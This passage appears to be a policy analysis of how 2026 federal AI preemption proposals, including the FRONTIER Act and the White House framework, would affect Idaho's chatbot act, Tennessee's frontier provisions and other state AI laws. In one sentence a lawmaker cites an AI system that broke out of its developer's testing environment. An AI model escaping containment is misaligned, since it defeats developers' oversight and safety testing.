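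Other laws are more likely targets. Georgia's SB 540 limits a chatbot's praise and its appeals to a child's guilt, so it regulates more speech than the other three, and its penalties give companies more reason to sue. CCIA had already asked the governor to veto it. Louisiana's disclosure rule for AI depictions of candidates concerns political speech, which courts protect most strongly. Tennessee's ban on advertising AI as a mental health professional is much safer, because the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

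Utah's HB 276 comes closest to the Minnesota ban that xAI is fighting. Its rules on fake intimate images also go further than the federal Take It Down Act, so the Justice Department's complaint about Minnesota would apply to Utah too. But a state law can go further than a federal one without conflicting with it, and a company can obey both. Utah's law is also easier to defend than Minnesota's because it allows such images when the person depicted consents and shields companies that maintain reasonable safeguards.

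## Congress, the governors and the midterm elections, March to December 2026

Congress spent much of 2026 working on a law to override state AI rules, which Trump's order could not do by itself, but had not passed one by the November elections. In March the White House asked for a ban on state rules about AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote narrower versions in June and July. Democrats then won both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027, and Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

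Two state measures make these proposals easier to compare. The first is Idaho's chatbot act, which requires AI notices and a suicide protocol and limits what a chatbot may say to minors. The second is a requirement that the largest developers publish plans for catastrophic risks, which Senator Ken Yager cut from his Tennessee bill in April after a call from the White House.

| Proposal | Idaho's chatbot act | Tennessee's frontier provisions |
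|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 20 | Probably survives, though the wording leaves room for doubt | Fall |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 4 | Survives | Fall for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Survives | Fall, with no end date |
| Trahan's floor preemption, November 19 | Survives where it is stricter than federal law or covers something federal law does not | Survive only where they are stricter than federal law |

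### The White House framework

The March 20 framework was a list of recommendations, so Congress would still have had to write the statute. As Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* summarizes the framework, Congress should override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their zoning power over data centers and their say over how their own police and schools use AI. They could also still enforce "laws of general applicability", including those that protect children and consumers.

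Tennessee's frontier provisions would clearly fall under this scheme, since they regulate the companies that develop models. Idaho's act is a harder case, despite the White House's talk of protecting children. A law of general applicability covers everyone, as a fraud statute covers both chatbot companies and used-car dealers. Idaho's act covers only conversational AI services, so on a strict reading that phrase would not protect it, and its survival would depend on whether requiring a notice every three hours is an undue burden. It probably isn't, and the White House had no political reason to attack such a law. But a judge would apply the words Congress chose, and a statute that copied the framework's language would have given chatbot companies an argument against Idaho's act.

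### The children's bills

Federal bills on the same subject as Idaho's act posed a greater threat to it. The GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 moratorium effort in the Senate, joined Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz on another bill about children, the CHATBOT Act.

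A federal ban on AI companions for minors would not by itself override Idaho's law, because a company could obey both. It could block minors from its companion and still give Idaho teenagers the required notices and parental tools on its general-purpose chatbot. Idaho's law would then matter less for companions, but it would lose force only if Congress expressly preempted state law on the subject. The White House outline from June, which referred to "state GUARD Acts", reportedly would have done so.

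The Tennessee provisions are outside this dispute, because neither children's bill deals with catastrophic risk.

### The June draft

On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on using or deploying models. The override would have ended after three years.

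Idaho's act would have survived because it regulates a product that a company offers to the public. An operator might retrain its model to keep it from flirting with minors, but the act doesn't require retraining, and a filter on the model's replies would also work. Tennessee's provisions would have been unenforceable until the three years ended.

Trahan's office published a list of laws the bill would displace, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the office said the bill would "federalize". Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also read the language as able to displace all three. In exchange, the bill would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their own safety frameworks, with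 penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that these duties closely matched those in the state laws they would replace.

The list also included the part of California's SB 942 that covers watermarks in AI-generated content. That matters for at least one Republican-led state, Utah, which modeled much of its new labeling law on SB 942. If California's watermark requirement counts as regulating development, Utah's rule for image generators probably does too.

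Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the March letter from Republican legislators, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Since the federal duties resembled the state ones, residents of the three frontier states would have lost little at first, but they would have been unable to tighten the rules if the models became more dangerous within three years, which is a real loss when the technology is changing this fast.

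Republican opponents included Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who considered federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, they had collected comments in the meantime and narrowed the preemption. Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that was among the critics in June, endorsed the new bill.

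The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it. Its thresholds are based on money counted over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
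| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verification organizations, which would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state bills let developers set their own standards.

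The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model or its release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for ten years.

In February the White House told Utah that a bill requiring safety plans was "unfixable". By July three House Republicans were sponsoring a federal bill with outside audits, licensed inspectors and a power to halt a model's development. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) gives their reasons. Franklin liked that the bill covered only a handful of companies and left startups alone. Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken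 out of its developer's testing environment that same week. These Republicans wanted Washington to be the one requiring safety plans, so for them the objection to Utah's bill can't have been that such plans are too burdensome.

### Section 9 and the two examples

Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits concerning that risk, and incident reporting. Under section 9(c), states could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors from harms arising from its use, and set rules for their own governments.

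Idaho's act survives because its duties fall outside those three areas. Google would count as a developer because it builds Gemini as well as offering it to the public, and the bill excludes only companies that are "solely" deployers. But being a developer matters only if the state law deals with one of the three areas. Even if Idaho's act did, the clause protecting minors would preserve most of it, and that clause explicitly covers parental controls and content promoting self-harm.

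Tennessee's frontier provisions fall under the first area almost word for word. The federal bill would bar states from requiring developers to disclose how they "identify, assess, manage, or mitigate catastrophic risks". Yager argued that his whole bill protected children, but that would not exempt these provisions, because the exception covers only laws "specifically relating to" the protection of minors. His child safety plans for chatbots would have been allowed. Section 9 would therefore split the Tennessee bill in nearly the same place as Yager did in April.

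The drafting is less tidy than the sponsors' account of it. Four parts could cause trouble.

The word "new" is ambiguous. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan states that section 9 targets the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but a state could argue that an existing law imposes nothing new. The phrase "adopt or enforce" supports the sponsors' reading, because it would be odd to forbid enforcement of laws that don't exist yet. That reading is probably right, but the sponsors could easily have named the date that separates old obligations from new ones.

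Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so its preemption would apply at once, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their first frameworks. If the bill had become law on March 1, 2027, the Illinois act would have lost its force that day, two months after taking effect, and the federal frameworks would not have been due until March 2028. Carson's group, ARI, criticized the immediate override in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. It also objected that the preemption, unlike the June draft's, would never expire, and that it might reach further than the sponsors intended.

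The definition of incident reporting supports that last worry. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and lists the failure of a safety mitigation as an example, without requiring a risk of catastrophe. If Iowa answered its critics by making chatbot companies report each failed crisis referral, a company that develops its own model could claim that section 9(b) bars the rule. Iowa would have a good argument for applying the rule to minors, because section 9(c) protects them. It would have a fair argument for adults, because the duty concerns a deployed product and the bill's own heading refers to "frontier AI" incidents. But a state should not have to litigate the question, and limiting the definition to catastrophic harm would remove the need.

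The July bill also omits the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, and ARI complained that it gave them no way to report a violation. Whistleblowing is not one of the three areas the bill closes to states, so a legislature could probably still protect employees who report dangers, as Utah's HB 286 would have done. This may be the only part of the failed frontier bills that a Republican-led state could pass without risking preemption.

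The bill would also let states help enforce it. A state attorney general who opted in would receive developers' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal government could join such a suit, and if it brought its own case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. Tennessee could not write its own frontier rule, but its attorney general could seek penalties from a company that broke the federal one, which is more enforcement power than the state has now.

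### Congress goes home

The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor as of September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Senate negotiators were working on a separate text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Tennessee's provisions would probably not survive such a law. Whether Idaho's act survived would depend on the exemptions, as it did in March.

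Members then left Washington to campaign. Trump met AI executives at the end of September and signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding", on internal and external reviews.

### The governors

On October 1, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association (NGA), announced a bipartisan group of governors on AI. His partner is the NGA's vice chair, Republican Governor Mike Braun of Indiana. Moore cited the White House meeting with executives as one of his reasons for organizing the states. ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026) quotes him as calling the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and saying that governors "cannot just sit on our hands".

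On November 22 the association published principles from what had become the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, lead the council with two Republicans, Braun and Spencer Cox of Utah. Both Republicans had signed AI laws in 2026. The leaders do not include the governors of Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa, or Ron DeSantis, who had fought longest for a state law.

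*‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the governors' principles, which would make the federal government responsible for the national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would keep the flexibility to protect their residents and to govern how people and organizations use AI. The governors want federal and state rules that do not duplicate or contradict each other or favor large companies over small ones, and safeguards that respond to risks for which there is credible evidence. They also want help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, independent safety reviews of advanced models, and a requirement that developers report serious breaches and incidents. In a television interview, they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to write national standards with the states.

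The principles would leave Idaho's act alone and assign most of Tennessee's frontier provisions to the federal government. This is a larger concession than the governors' warnings to Congress suggest. Their division between development and use is roughly that of the June draft, and section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. Unlike the White House, the governors want the federal government to act in the areas they are giving up. Cox's involvement is notable given the fate of Utah's HB 286, whose supporters would have welcomed the independent reviews he was now endorsing.

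The principles also don't specify what should happen if Congress takes over regulation of frontier risk and then writes weak rules or none, so a governor could cite them for or against the FRONTIER Act.

The next day, Charles (2026) objected in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, that the governors wanted a role in regulating a technology they admitted they barely understood. This objection would be strong if the governors had proposed to write technical standards for models, but they proposed to leave that work to federal authorities and independent reviewers. It would also count against a national rule, since few members of Congress understand AI better than the governors do.

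### What the elections changed

Democrats will hold both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight of the industry. Investors seem to have expected something similar, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan proposed floor preemption, under which federal law displaces weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones standing. This was a considerable change for Trahan, who co-wrote section 9 and in July had praised a "single, clear national standard". A floor would not create a single standard, because developers would still have to check whether Illinois or any other state had gone further than the federal requirements.

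This would clearly benefit Democratic-led states with strict laws, but its effect on Republican-led states would be mixed. If Congress required every chatbot to remind minors hourly that it is not human, that rule would replace Idaho's three-hour rule. Idaho's ban on unpredictable rewards would stand unless federal law had something stricter on the subject. The drafters should specify in the text whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Otherwise someone else would have to decide, and a company would prefer whichever method displaced more of Idaho's law.

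If the FRONTIER Act's duties were a floor that states could exceed, little of Tennessee's frontier provisions would survive, because the federal duties are stricter in most respects. The main exception is the threshold, since Tennessee would have covered developers with revenue of $500 million in one year, whatever they spent on AI. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained a frontier model but spent only $800 million on AI over three years would not have to publish a framework under the federal bill. Tennessee could impose that duty if the federal rules were a floor, but not under section 9(b) as introduced. The federal bill would, however, cover a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending, which Tennessee would have missed.

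Even with Democratic control, a federal floor is unlikely to become law soon. Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to reach a final vote. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes, but the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors backed it partly because it would set a uniform standard, which a floor would not. The most likely compromise combines the two approaches, perhaps with a ceiling on frontier rules and a floor for all rules about children. After January, the election results will make it very hard to pass a broad override of state laws that lacks federal protections, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025.

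That gives supporters of a broad override a reason to hurry. H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress, and they would have to reintroduce it in the new one. The annual defense bill, which Republicans tried to use for the same purpose in 2025, is the obvious vehicle for a last attempt while they still control both chambers.

### The 2027 state sessions

Legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee left part of the subject for further study. The frontier bills in all three states are dead, so sponsors would have to introduce new ones when the legislatures return in January. Texas holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the one that begins in January will be the first in which legislators can amend the state's 2025 AI law.

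The chatbot laws are easier to fix. The legislatures of Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa and Georgia all meet before those laws apply in July 2027. Iowa could delete the words "develops and" from its definition of an operator, as Idaho and Nebraska did. Idaho and Nebraska could stop exempting companion chatbots inside social media apps. None of these changes would conflict with the June draft, the FRONTIER Act or the governors' principles. If a federal law set a minimum standard, a stricter state chatbot law would be safer from preemption than a weak one.

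A new frontier AI bill is riskier. Its sponsor would face the same White House and the same undefined threat to broadband money, and Congress might override the law within a year or two. Congress is less likely to override whistleblower protections, which a legislature could pass separately.
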